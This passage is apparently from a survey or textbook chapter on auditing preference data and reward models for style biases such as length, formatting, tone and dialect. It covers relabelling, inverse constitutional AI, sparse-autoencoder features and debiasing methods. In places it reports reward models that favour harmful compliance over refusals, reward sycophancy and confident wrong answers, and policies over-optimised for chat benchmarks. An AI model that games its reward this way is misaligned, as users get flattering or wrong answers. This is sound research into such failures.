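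The check also doesn't show that length caused the 47 errors, because a tired rater clicking at random would sometimes choose a poor long answer, and the method would flag that label too. Min and colleagues conclude that biases among raters are not uncommon, but the 13 errors in the random sample could be ordinary noise.

### Judging the pairs again

Noise and bias produce different patterns of error. A careless rater makes mistakes at similar rates whether the longer or the shorter answer is right, while a rater who likes length makes them more often when the shorter answer is right. Measuring these rates requires judges to re-evaluate a random sample of the dataset, rather than a sample of suspicious labels, without knowing which answer the original rater chose.

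In the 1,000-pair example, perfect relabelling would find that raters wrongly chose the shorter answer in 70 of the 700 pairs where the longer one was right (10%), and wrongly chose the longer answer in 60 of the 300 pairs where the shorter one was right (20%). Raters were therefore twice as likely to go wrong when the shorter answer was right, even though the error totals alone would suggest a slight bias toward short answers.

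With 100 random pairs, the 10-point difference would have a standard error of about 8 points, so it could easily be chance. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error falls to 2.6 points. An audit of this kind therefore needs at least several hundred careful judgements, which is why auditors more often use tests that take less work.

New judges can still see how long each answer is even when the original label is hidden. If they share the old raters' tastes, they will repeat the same mistakes and the audit will miss them. They therefore need time, sources to check claims against, and instructions on what counts as better, which the original raters often lacked. They could also check a plain list of each answer's claims before seeing the answers themselves, so that layout and tone can't affect their judgement of accuracy. Having two people judge each pair independently gives an estimate of how often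 the new labels are wrong. An auditor needs that estimate because a 10% error rate was enough to create a false preference for length in the regression.

Relabelling is the only one of the four tests that compares the dataset's own labels with a stated standard. With good judges, it can therefore show that raters departed from that standard more often in favour of one style. It is least useful for pairs in which both answers meet the standard equally well, because there is no mistake to find. Those pairs can still train a reward model to favour longer answers, and only counterfactual pairs can show whether raters prefer length itself in such cases.

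## How can an audit find preferences nobody suspected?

An auditor who only checks whether raters prefer bold type won't discover that they also mark down advice about sustainability. Researchers have tried two ways of finding preferences that nobody thought to test. In the first, a language model reads labelled pairs of answers and proposes reasons for the raters' choices. In the second, a small neural network first learns how the answers in a dataset tend to differ, without using the labels.

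### Principles proposed by a language model

In constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a language model judges answers by a written list of principles called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, worked in the opposite direction. They started from existing labels and searched for a short list of principles that would let a language model reproduce as many of those labels as possible. Their procedure has five steps:

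1. A language model sees one pair at a time, with its label, and proposes principles that would explain the choice. For the bicycle pair, it might propose "choose the answer that compliments the user" and "choose the answer with a bulleted list".
2. A clustering algorithm groups principles with similar meanings.
3. The program keeps one principle from each group, picked at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the labelled pairs, and reports which answer the principle favours or that it isn't relevant.
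5. The program drops principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs or that don't help to predict the labels. It ranks the rest by correct predictions minus incorrect ones and keeps the top few.

Suppose one principle applies to 40 of 100 pairs and predicts 30 of them correctly, while another applies to 15 and predicts them all correctly. The first scores 20 (30 correct minus 10 incorrect) and the second scores 15, so the procedure ranks the broader principle higher even though it is less accurate.

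To check that the procedure can recover known rules, Findeis and colleagues made datasets of 30 pairs. In one, the labels followed three arbitrary rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The constitutions the procedure produced often came close to the rules behind the labels.

They then used human labels from AlpacaEval, finding principles on 65 pairs and testing them on another 65. GPT-4o reproduced the labels about as well with a constitution as without one. This is weak evidence that the principles explain the raters' choices, because GPT-4o already shared most of the raters' preferences. The researchers therefore reversed every label and repeated the experiment. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels without a constitution and 66% with one, so the principles must have contained information about the labels. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance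 with the same constitutions, so the result depends on how well the judge can follow principles it would normally reject.

Findeis and colleagues point out that a constitution leaves out some of the information in the labels and that other constitutions might fit equally well. For example, "choose the longer answer" and "choose the more thorough answer" would give the same winner in most pairs, so high agreement doesn't show which one the raters followed.

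### Learning how two answers differ

The second approach starts by measuring how two answers differ, instead of asking a language model to guess why raters chose one. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) first converted each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The researchers then subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. The result represents how the two answers differ, but people can't tell from the numbers what the difference is.

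To make these differences readable, they trained a sparse autoencoder on each dataset. This small network converts the 1,536 numbers into 32 features, only about four of which are active in a typical pair, and reconstructs the original numbers from those few. Training makes the reconstruction as accurate as possible, so the features come to represent differences that recur across many pairs. For the bicycle pair, the active features might correspond to Markdown formatting and praise for the user. A feature's sign shows which answer has more of it, and a value of zero means the feature doesn't distinguish the two.

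The features have no names at first. GPT-5 wrote five descriptions of each feature, each explaining what set the answers apart in a different set of five pairs where the feature was strongly active. For each description, a smaller model then judged which answer fitted it better in 300 new pairs. The researchers kept the description whose judgements correlated best with the feature's values, and discarded the feature if even that correlation could be due to chance. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed.

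Only the last step uses the labels. For each named feature, a logistic regression estimates how much the feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen when the difference in word count is held constant.

### What a dataset can measure and what its raters prefer

This order of steps separates what Movva and colleagues call "measurable preferences", the features that vary within pairs, from "expressed preferences", the features that also predict the label. If both answers in every pair share a feature, as with the encyclopaedic style of the Wikipedia pairs, the dataset can't be used to measure a preference for it.

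The preferences a dataset can measure depend heavily on how its answers were produced. In PRISM and in Community Alignment, another dataset of conversations about values, participants received the same instruction about what to discuss. PRISM's answers came from many language models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers to each prompt that had to reflect diverse values. Their style is fairly consistent, but they differ in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget travel.

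Before paying for labels, developers can check which preferences a dataset will be able to measure, because the first two steps need only the answers.

### How much do the features explain?

To test whether the features capture what matters to raters, Movva and colleagues used them to predict the labels and compared the result with an ordinary reward model. They measured accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the model gives answer A a higher chance of winning in a random pair where the rater chose A than in a random pair where the rater chose B. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

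| Dataset | Sparse features | Reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.766 | 67% |

A few features predict Arena votes almost as well as a reward model does, but on HH-RLHF they miss most of what a reward model can learn. A list of that dataset's preferences is therefore far from complete. Much of the loss occurs before the sparse autoencoder is applied, since even a regression on the full embeddings reaches only 0.647.

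The AUC tests the features' numerical values, not their names. The names describe those values only loosely, as the average correlation between a feature's values and the judgements based on its description is just 0.33. This can mislead readers. In PRISM, two features with similar names had opposite effects: "neutral, impersonal tone; avoids first-person opinions" raised an answer's win rate by 5 points, while "avoids personal opinions; uses a neutral, informational tone" lowered it by 8. One of these effects could be noise, but more likely at least one name leaves out something important. Movva and colleagues recommend treating the names as a starting point and reading pairs with a range of feature values.

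Another test used the explanations that some Community Alignment raters wrote for their choices. For 5,000 pairs, a language model checked whether the explanation mentioned any of the pair's four active features. It found a match in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features.

This is good evidence that the names describe real differences between answers, but weaker evidence that those differences decided the choice. Inactive features don't distinguish the two answers, so raters had little reason to mention them. The judge also ignored direction, so it would have counted a match even if the feature was "does not discuss AI" and the rater had praised the discussion of AI.

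The researchers also compared their method with inverse constitutional AI, taking the ten strongest features or principles from each on each of five datasets. With length held constant, 43 of their 50 features significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 principles from inverse constitutional AI. The principles tended to be general, such as preferring answers that address the request with creativity and clarity, and none captured the Arena voters' preference for Markdown. However, in a regression that included both sets for the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, eight principles remained significant and only four features did, so an auditor could reasonably use both methods.

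### No single style wins everywhere

The table shows some of the preferences that Movva and colleagues found. The third column is an answer's win rate when it has more of a feature than the other answer, minus its win rate when it has less. Because the order of the two answers was random, half of this difference lies on each side of 50%, which gives the approximate win rates in the last column.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate, in points | Win rate of the answer with more of it |
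|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Markdown headings, lists or bold type | +19 | 60% |
| Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 40% |
| Arena | Refusal of the request | −31 | 35% |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection in place of a direct answer | −14 | 43% |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 | 55% |
| PRISM | Definitive opinions | −8 | 46% |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 | 54% |
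| Reddit | Definite answer | +8 | 54% |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of a list | −48 | 26% |

PRISM's raters preferred a neutral, formal tone, while Reddit's voters preferred informal language. Of these findings, the PRISM result is the closest to a preference for encyclopaedic writing. However, PRISM's participants were encouraged to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, where neutrality may matter more than it does for a subject like cooking.

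Each dataset has its own set of features, so comparing them fairly requires measuring the same features in all of them. A language model judged which answer had more of each of twelve features in 10,000 pairs per dataset. The voters on Reddit and the Arena often disagreed with the raters in the other three datasets. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and the Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone was a clear advantage on the Arena but the largest disadvantage of the twelve features in PRISM. A developer who mixes these datasets is training a reward model on contradictory preferences, and the tone it learns to favor may depend on which labels are stronger or more numerous.

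The findings on politeness are also mixed. In HH-RLHF, affirmation and good wishes made no difference, but a generic closing question such as "Anything else?" raised the win rate by 8 points. On the Arena, answers that left out pleasantries and comments about the answer itself won slightly more often.

Raters in several datasets disliked uncertainty, but the feature in HH-RLHF combines uncertainty with failing to answer. A rater might reject "I'm not sure, what do you mean?" and still like an answer that gives the facts and says which are uncertain. PRISM's raters disliked definitive opinions, but they disliked a refusal to give any opinion 14 points more.

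Structured formatting comes closest to a universal preference, and Movva and colleagues describe it as consistent across datasets. In PRISM, however, general answers without lists or steps won slightly more often. In Community Alignment, lists beat prose by a wide margin, but raters disagreed about this feature far more than about any other, and an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. The strength of the preference also varied with age, education and gender.

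### Correlations that a reward model can learn

All these figures are correlations. Movva and colleagues write that they can't be sure the features caused the choices, but that a reward model can learn a feature whether or not it caused them.

In one of the strongest findings, answers in Community Alignment that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. The raters were probably rejecting advice that nobody had asked for. In one pair, a user who asked for elegant outfits for a formal event was told to rent clothes or buy them second-hand. In another, a beginner who wanted to build a website was told to consider its environmental impact. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these pairs could still learn to mark down sustainability, even when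 the user asks about it.

If stronger models also format more, some of the Arena's 19-point preference for Markdown reflects the quality of their answers. The regression holds length constant but not which model wrote the answer. LMSYS's style control, which accounts for both, gave much smaller effects. By its coefficients, an answer one standard deviation ahead on headers, lists and bold type together would win only about 52% of the time. The two analyses used different votes and measured formatting differently, so they aren't strictly comparable.

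The regression also leaves out correctness. The researchers removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right. So definite answers on Reddit may win either because voters like certainty or because people who know the answer tend to state it plainly.

In the Arena pairs where the refusal feature was most active, one answer typically declined a harmful or sexual request and the other complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. To test how these labels affect a reward model, Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 of them and trained a small reward model on the altered data. They tested it on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%.

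| Training data | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original Arena labels | 8.9% |
| 1,000 labels reversed | 46.2% |

The model's accuracy on other tests, including mathematics and following instructions, didn't change significantly. Since the researchers changed only the labels, the labels must have caused the difference. So the method had found a small group of pairs with a large effect without anyone suspecting them first. The experiment doesn't show why people voted as they did. They may have wanted the harmful content or disliked getting no answer.

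The same pairs affect Arena's rankings. Reversing their labels changed the ratings of 16 of 30 models by at least 50 Elo points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

### Features inside a reward model

An audit of labels shows what a reward model could learn, but not what it uses to score answers. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a sparse autoencoder into a reward model so that they could inspect its scores (*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*).

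They first trained the autoencoder on a Llama 3 model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally as it reads a text. They took these from the middle layer, at the last token of each sentence, because they wanted features of whole passages instead of single words. In the version with 8 billion parameters, this gives about 65,000 possible features, of which 192 can be active at once. The researchers then removed the layers above the autoencoder and trained the rest as a reward model on about 80,000 Skywork pairs, keeping the autoencoder's own parameters fixed. The score of an answer is a weighted sum:

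score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M.

Here z is how active a feature is, and w is the weight the reward model has learned for it. Most z values are zero, so every score breaks down into a limited number of contributions. GPT-4o described each feature based on passages that activated it. One feature corresponds to calculations and programming and has a weight of +0.0008. Another corresponds to ethical considerations, such as privacy and respect.

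A feature with a positive weight may still decide few comparisons. For example, both answers to a mathematics question will probably activate the calculation feature, and if they activate it equally, its contributions cancel.

The design also lets people edit a preference. Lowering a feature's weight reduces its contribution wherever it is active and leaves every other score unchanged. When Zhang, Shi and colleagues edited a set of safety-related features, scores shifted substantially on the targeted data and very little elsewhere. They also report that the model did better than conventional reward models on RewardBench 2, so making scores interpretable needn't make them less accurate.

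In principle, a developer could use the same method to find a feature for bold headings and set its weight to zero. But the calculation and ethics features concern content, and the safety experiment doesn't show that a stylistic preference would be as easy to isolate. A preference for polished writing could be spread across many features, some of which also respond to clear explanations.

### How much of a preference can be put into words?

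Both kinds of audit end in a list of descriptions, so they can report only preferences that someone can describe. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, estimated how much such descriptions leave out. They collected 317 million judgements that people had made in ordinary life, such as editors' selections, decisions to accept papers, and upvotes. The judgements covered 2.8 million texts in seven fields: code, mathematics, law, academic papers, journalism, fiction and humour.

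For each of 42 prediction tasks, they compared three kinds of model. The first used only checks that a program can run, such as whether code passes its tests. The second added criteria in words, which a language model applied to each text. The third was a language model trained directly on the texts and judgements, with the criteria scores as extra input. The share of the predictable preference that words can capture is then

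(AUC with checks and criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5).

For upvotes on stories in Reddit's WritingPrompts community, the two AUCs were 0.665 and 0.792, so the share is 0.165 / 0.292, or 57%. Reaching that share took 144 criteria. With only eight, the AUC was 0.607, or a share of 37%. A short constitution that people can easily read may therefore miss much of what a longer one would capture.

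The criteria accounted for at least 85% of the predictable part of choices in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and for between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and academic peer review. Individual tasks varied more, with experts' choices the easiest to put into words and community votes the hardest. In fiction, the criteria accounted for all of the predictable part of experts' "best of" lists but only 57% of the predictable part of crowd ratings. The shares differed less in peer review, where they were 64% for prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. If this pattern holds for preference data, verbal audits will explain forum votes less completely than they explain the choices of a few trained raters.

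The researchers estimated how many criteria they had missed from how often new searches still produced new ones, and concluded that finding the rest would add little. A gap remained even after they tried better prompts, stronger judges and other ways of combining the criteria.

A second objection is that the full model may predict judgements from clues unrelated to quality. Spangher and colleagues searched for such clues and removed their influence, which lowered the full model's AUC toward 0.73 on the WritingPrompts task. At 0.73, the criteria would account for about 72% of the predictable preference instead of 57%.

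Spangher and colleagues don't claim that the remainder is tacit knowledge, which people share but can't state. Two people who read texts with a large gap could name the qualities they noticed (clear writing, a twist or a new idea), so part of the problem may be that a language model can't recognise originality from a description of it. People wrote most of the texts, and nobody has repeated the analysis on pairs of chatbot answers.

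A model based only on the criteria can choose a different text from the full model, which also captures preferences outside them. When Spangher and colleagues had both models pick the best item from a group, the full model matched people's actual choice more often in 13 of 16 tasks. Its advantage was 17 percentage points for paper citations and 6 for story upvotes. Among a separate set of mostly machine-written stories, the criteria-based model favoured rising tension, a clear payoff and dialogue, while the full model favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and a distinctive voice. No readers judged these stories, so it is unknown which model's choices they would have preferred.

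## When is a preference for style a mistake?

To call a skew toward some style a bias, an auditor needs a standard for what raters should have chosen. Researchers disagree about that standard. Some treat style as part of what makes an answer good, so they don't consider a preference for it a mistake. Others call the preference a mistake when the style hides errors, or when raters would change their choice after thinking about it.

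### The case for rewarding style

Critics of RLHF have called it "just style transfer", meaning that it changes how a model presents information without improving the model. In "Beyond 'Just Style'", an appendix to his textbook, Lambert replies that style and information are hard to separate and that people value style for its own sake, which is why a retelling of familiar material can become a bestseller. He attributes the high Arena scores of Llama 3's chat models to a more entertaining personality, and notes that these models were also more succinct than others of the time. He writes that making a model more fun to use "is delivered value", even if RLHF does nothing else.

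The appendix shows how Tulu 3 70B explained RLHF before and after preference training. The later answer is nearly twice as long and has numbered points and bold labels. Lambert describes the information in the two as similar, but only the later answer mentions recommendation systems and the risk of misuse. Because both style and content differ, the example supports his view that they come together, but it can't show how much the style is worth without the content.

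Lambert thinks many developers took this training much too far, producing models that did well on chat benchmarks but worse at mathematics or coding. He also accepts that long answers can seem more trustworthy to people who judge them quickly. His example of a good balance is Starling Beta, a 2024 model. Its answers grew longer during training, and it rose ten places on Arena. But the higher rank is weak evidence that the extra length was useful, because Arena's rankings come from the same voters whose taste is in dispute.

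In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to make its scores as unrelated to length as possible. They acknowledge that the true correlation between length and human preference may not be zero, because a thorough explanation with evidence is usually longer than a vague one, and some users ask for detail.

On Anthropic's conversation data, the corrected version of a Qwen model agreed with raters more often when they had chosen the shorter answer (65.7% of pairs, up from 56.9%) and less often when they had chosen the longer one (73.6%, down from 80.7%). Zhao and colleagues argue that this drop is not a loss, because a model that scored answers only by length would get every pair right where raters chose the longer answer. That may be true of some pairs, but in others the longer answer may have been better, and the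 corrected model now gets those wrong. The accuracy figures can't separate the two cases without an independent standard of quality.

### Four standards and one houseplant

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes raters preferring a fluent wrong answer in its list of common errors in preference data. It also says that some tasks may have no single correct preference, because one user wants detail that another finds too long. A preference can reflect a mistake about facts or a difference in taste, and many real choices involve both.

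Suppose a user asks how to look after a peace lily, and a rater prefers the first of two answers. The first has a heading and five bold tips, on light, water, feeding, repotting and pets, all stated without hedging. Four of the tips are right, but the fifth wrongly says that the plant is safe for cats. Chewing it irritates a cat's mouth and can make the cat vomit. The second answer correctly says, in two plain sentences, that the plant probably does best out of direct sun and needs water when the top of the soil feels dry.

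| Standard | The choice is a mistake if | Verdict on the peace lily |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable truth | the chosen answer makes a false claim that the other avoids | Mistake |
| Careful experts | experts with time and sources would choose the other answer | Mistake according to a vet, perhaps not according to a gardener |
| Reconsideration | the rater would change it after learning of the error | Probably a mistake if the rater has a cat, perhaps not otherwise |
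| Harm to a group | rewarding such answers makes the model worse for some users | Mistake, because it puts cats and their owners at risk |

Judging a preference by whether the chosen answer is true gives the most definite result, but it doesn't account for how much each claim matters. If the false claim were the year in which a botanist named the plant, choosing that answer would still count as a mistake, though few experts, raters or cat owners would object to the choice. The truth standard also can't be used to choose between two correct answers, which is when taste matters most.

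Experts can weigh the one error against the two correct tips, on feeding and repotting, that the plain answer lacks. But someone has to choose the experts, and experts have tastes too. Wu and Aji's experts also found long correct answers more helpful than short ones, so agreement with experts doesn't prove that a preference for length is justified.

The reconsideration standard leaves the decision to the rater, so it is the most compatible with Lambert's defence of style. A rater who learns about the cats and still prefers the formatted answer has made an informed choice. But raters choose on behalf of other people. A rater without a cat could stand by the choice, and a model trained on it could still mislead a user who has one.

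The harm standard covers those users, even if they are a small minority. Its weakness is that almost any style is worse for somebody. For example, headings may help people who skim and annoy people who read every word. An auditor therefore has to decide how much harm counts and whether the gain to other users can outweigh it.

Even when a choice is a mistake, style may not have caused it, because the rater may have wanted the extra tips. To find out, an auditor could put the same five tips, including the false one, into plain prose. Suppose 70% of raters chose the formatted version over the two-sentence answer, and only 50% chose the plain version over it. By the truth standard, every choice of either version would be a mistake, but formatting would account for only 20 of the 70 percentage points.

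### Would raters stand by their choices?

The reconsideration standard assumes that raters have a settled preference to return to. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that they often don't. Drawing on decades of research into opinion surveys, they divide raters' responses into four types:

- non-attitudes, where the rater has no preference but gives an answer because the task requires one
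- constructed preferences, which the rater puts together on the spot from whatever stands out
- measurement artifacts, such as a rating from someone who misread the task
- genuine preferences, which may still be unsettled.

Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which one person scored the same answer from the same model at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

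These proportions can't be generalised to all ratings, because the researchers picked the 44 cases for being inconsistent. The classification also depends on their judgement of what a person could plausibly care about. They classed all 18 cases of greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes because they saw nothing in such exchanges to prefer. But a score may depend on what other answers the rater had just seen.

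It is unclear how common such reversals are. In the main results for PRISM, 19.9% of closely matched pairs have conflicting scores, compared with about 55% in an appendix that uses a much larger set of pairs. Even the lower figure includes many pairs whose answers weren't identical, so some of the differences in score may be reasonable.

PluriHarms is a dataset in which people rate how harmful requests are. On three pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. This suggests that wording alone can change a judgement considerably, although three pairs are a small sample of wordings.

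Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such instability isn't random, so it may not cancel out over many ratings. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half did, and removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

Their measure of inconsistency makes this result less certain. It compares how much a person's ratings vary across different requests on one topic with how much they vary within random groups of that person's ratings. Someone who carefully separates mild requests from serious ones could therefore look inconsistent, while someone who rates everything on the topic as very harmful would look consistent. The researchers say it is an open question whether filtering raters in this way would improve a reward model.

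None of these experiments concerns a choice between styles, and Ghafouri's team accept that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes easier than judging an abstract value. Still, raters in the small study of assistants' memory changed 32% of their choices when shown the same comparisons three days later. A test of reconsideration would need to allow for this. If 32% of raters changed their minds when merely asked again about the peace lily, and 50% did so after learning that the plant is bad for cats, only the difference of 18 points would be due to the new information.

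A rater who answers consistently can also be answering a different question from the one the developers meant. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each could give the same answer every time, so repeating the questions would not reveal that they interpret the word differently. A developer who mistook this for a difference in taste might build a separate model for each rater when clearer instructions would have been enough.

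### When the cost falls on one group

A reward model can fail some users because of how they write. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) compared how 17 reward models perform on African American Language (AAL) and on what they call White Mainstream English, the variety usually treated as standard. AAL is a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak.

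They took 1,843 non-programming items from RewardBench and used software to translate each prompt and both its answers into AAL. The software applies ten grammatical rules, such as dropping "is" from some sentences, and ten rules that change spelling to reflect pronunciation. AAL speakers had checked these rules in earlier studies and found that the spelling changes kept the meaning well (4.69 out of 5) but were only moderately natural (3.01 out of 5).

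All 17 reward models were less accurate on the items translated into African American Language (AAL). Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In one case, a user asked for the PIN of their partner's iPhone. One reward model scored the refusal above the answer that gave a PIN when the text was in mainstream English, but did the opposite when it was in AAL.

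This drop in accuracy is a mistake by more than one standard. If the translation keeps the meaning, the better answer is still better, so the reward model is choosing wrongly more often because of the dialect. It is unclear how much of the drop is due to AAL itself and how much to awkward translation, such as the word "uploat" in one translated answer. Mainstream text with the same number of unusual spellings would have been a useful control.

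Mire's team also compared the scores of each answer in the two varieties. On the translated items, every model scored mainstream English higher on average, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. But on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly Twitter posts, six models gave significantly higher scores to mainstream English, nine to AAL and two to neither. These texts had no prompts and looked little like a chatbot's answers, so they are a poor test of how reward models behave in normal use. Still, the mixed result means that the models don't penalise AAL wherever it appears.

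When the prompt was in African American Language (AAL), all 17 reward models scored a reply in mainstream English higher than one in AAL. A language model trained with them would learn to answer AAL speakers in mainstream English. Mire and colleagues consider this harmful because it treats one group's language as the norm. But they also cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. Some AAL speakers may want a chatbot to use AAL, while others may find it inauthentic.

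Lower accuracy for AAL speakers is clearly a failure by the harm standard, but a preference for mainstream replies may or may not be. Finding out would require asking the people affected, and their answers may differ. The experiments also don't show where the preference came from. The researchers found little AAL in the preference datasets they examined, which could explain the lower accuracy, but they didn't test raters.

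### Can a reward model follow a stated preference?

Where tastes differ legitimately, any fixed bonus for a style will suit some users and not others. For instance, about 18% of the raters in Community Alignment seemed to prefer paragraphs to lists. A developer could avoid favoring one taste over another by giving the reward model each user's preferences. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models can use such information.

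The benchmark's 288 imaginary users combine 18 sets of values, based on real responses to the World Values Survey, with 16 sets of style preferences. Each user prefers long or concise answers, hard or easy reading, high or low confidence, and a warm or cold tone. GPT-4o wrote answers to 24 questions, such as whether family is important, and rewrote them in different styles. This gave 165,888 comparisons, each with one answer that fits the user better by the benchmark's rules. The researchers tested four general language models as judges and two reward models from the Skywork series.

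With no information about the user, the best-performing model chose the right answer 42% of the time. With the full profile, which contains about 200 statements about values and four about style, it reached about 75%. GPT-4.1, acting as a judge and given only the relevant statements, was right more than 99% of the time. The gap suggests that the hard part is finding those statements in a long profile, but it exaggerates the difficulty because GPT-4.1 is stronger than the six models tested and the researchers had kept only the conversations on which it succeeded.

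The models also had preferences when they knew nothing about the user. Most favoured answers that were longer, colder in tone and harder to read, while Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred concise ones. The preference for a colder tone is further evidence against the claim that reward models generally favour politeness, though a cold answer can still be polite. The evidence on confidence is less clear, because the paper's results section names only GPT-4.1 Mini as preferring confident answers, while its discussion says that five of the six models preferred long, confident ones.

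Ghate and colleagues then had the models choose between an answer that agreed with the user's values but had the wrong style and one that had the right style but fitted the values less well. When not told which mattered more, the models chose the answer in the right style about two times in three, an average of 33 percentage points more often than the other answer. The preference for style remained when the profile contained equal numbers of statements about style and values, so the length of the list of values doesn't explain it.

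The researchers describe this as a bias toward style over substance. It may be one, since many people would rather read an awkward answer they agree with than a pleasant one they disagree with. The benchmark puts the user's values ahead of style when the two conflict, but the models didn't receive that rule in the neutral setting, and no real users judged the answers. Recognising a long or warm answer may also be easier for the models than inferring a user's view of religion from a survey response. Telling the models to put values first raised their accuracy, so missing instructions explain at least part of the problem.

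A reward model that followed every user's style profile perfectly would settle disagreements about taste, such as whether to use lists or paragraphs, but it would help less with factual errors. A user may ask for confident answers with clear headings and still need to know that a peace lily is unsafe for cats, and a style profile doesn't help the reward model spot a false claim that the plant is safe.

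## Can one bias be removed without creating another?

Developers who decide that their reward model rewards length too much can change the preference pairs, train the reward model differently, correct its scores afterwards, or penalise the policy for writing long answers. Any of these can shorten answers, but length tends to come with other features, such as detail, hedging and correctness, so changing the reward for length can affect those too.

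### Balancing the pairs

The simplest remedy, which Singhal and colleagues used, is to delete pairs until the longer answer is preferred as often as the shorter one, but this can remove too much. In the 1,000-pair audit example, raters chose the longer answer in 690 pairs and the shorter one in 310, so a developer would delete 380 of the 690 at random.

| | Before balancing | After balancing |
|---|---|---|
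| Pairs | 1,000 | 620 |
| Correct labels where the longer answer is right | 90% | 80% |
| Correct labels where the shorter answer is right | 80% | 90% |

Balancing the labels in this example replaces the raters' bias toward length with an equally strong bias against it. Only about half of the longer answers' lead came from the raters' preference for length. The rest came from those answers being right more often, but balancing removes the whole lead.

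According to a summary by Lamparth and colleagues, Bu and colleagues (2025) found that balancing made reward scores less dependent on length but worse at predicting people's preferences. On prompts where people favoured the longer answer, the reward model failed more than twice as often as before balancing.

Developers can also change the data more selectively. Bharadwaj's team added rewritten answers, and Movva's team reversed the labels of a problematic group of pairs.

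### Two scores in place of one

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), an early method that changes the reward model's training, keeps all the pairs. It gives the reward model two final layers, called heads, which use the same internal representation but output separate scores, q for quality and l for length. The sum of the two scores has to predict the raters' choices:

−log σ([q(chosen) + l(chosen)] − [q(rejected) + l(rejected)]).

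A second loss separates the two heads:

|correlation of q with length| − correlation of l with length.

Reducing this loss pushes the first correlation toward 0 and the second toward 1. A third loss keeps the weights of the two heads at right angles, so they rely on different parts of the representation. After training, developers discard the length head and tune the policy on q alone. If the formatted answer in the bicycle pair led by 1.0, with 0.8 from l and 0.2 from q, the policy would train on a lead of only 0.2.

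Two-head training assumes that quality is uncorrelated with length, which is a disputed standard. If thorough answers are usually longer, some of the reward for thoroughness ends up in the length head, which developers discard. Bu and colleagues tested this method alongside balancing and found the same problems with both, including the doubled failure rate on prompts that need long answers.

### Reward models that dislike length

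Some recent reward models already seem to have overcorrected for bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another*: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

For school mathematics problems, the researchers compared a wrong answer with an ordinary and a wordy version of a correct one. The wrong answers averaged 184 words, the ordinary correct ones 171, and the wordy correct ones 477. A reward model without a length bias would prefer the two correct versions to the wrong answer equally often.

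The older model usually preferred the wordy correct answers to the wrong ones, but chose the ordinary correct answers no more often than chance. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues argue that such efforts can create a bias toward brevity. They tested only finished models, so they can't show how much of the bias came from the curation.

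Other biases persist in these models. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer began that way, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The models also showed sycophancy, sensitivity to the order of answers, and a tendency to reward or penalise text for resembling a particular language model's writing.

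### Removing a direction from the representation

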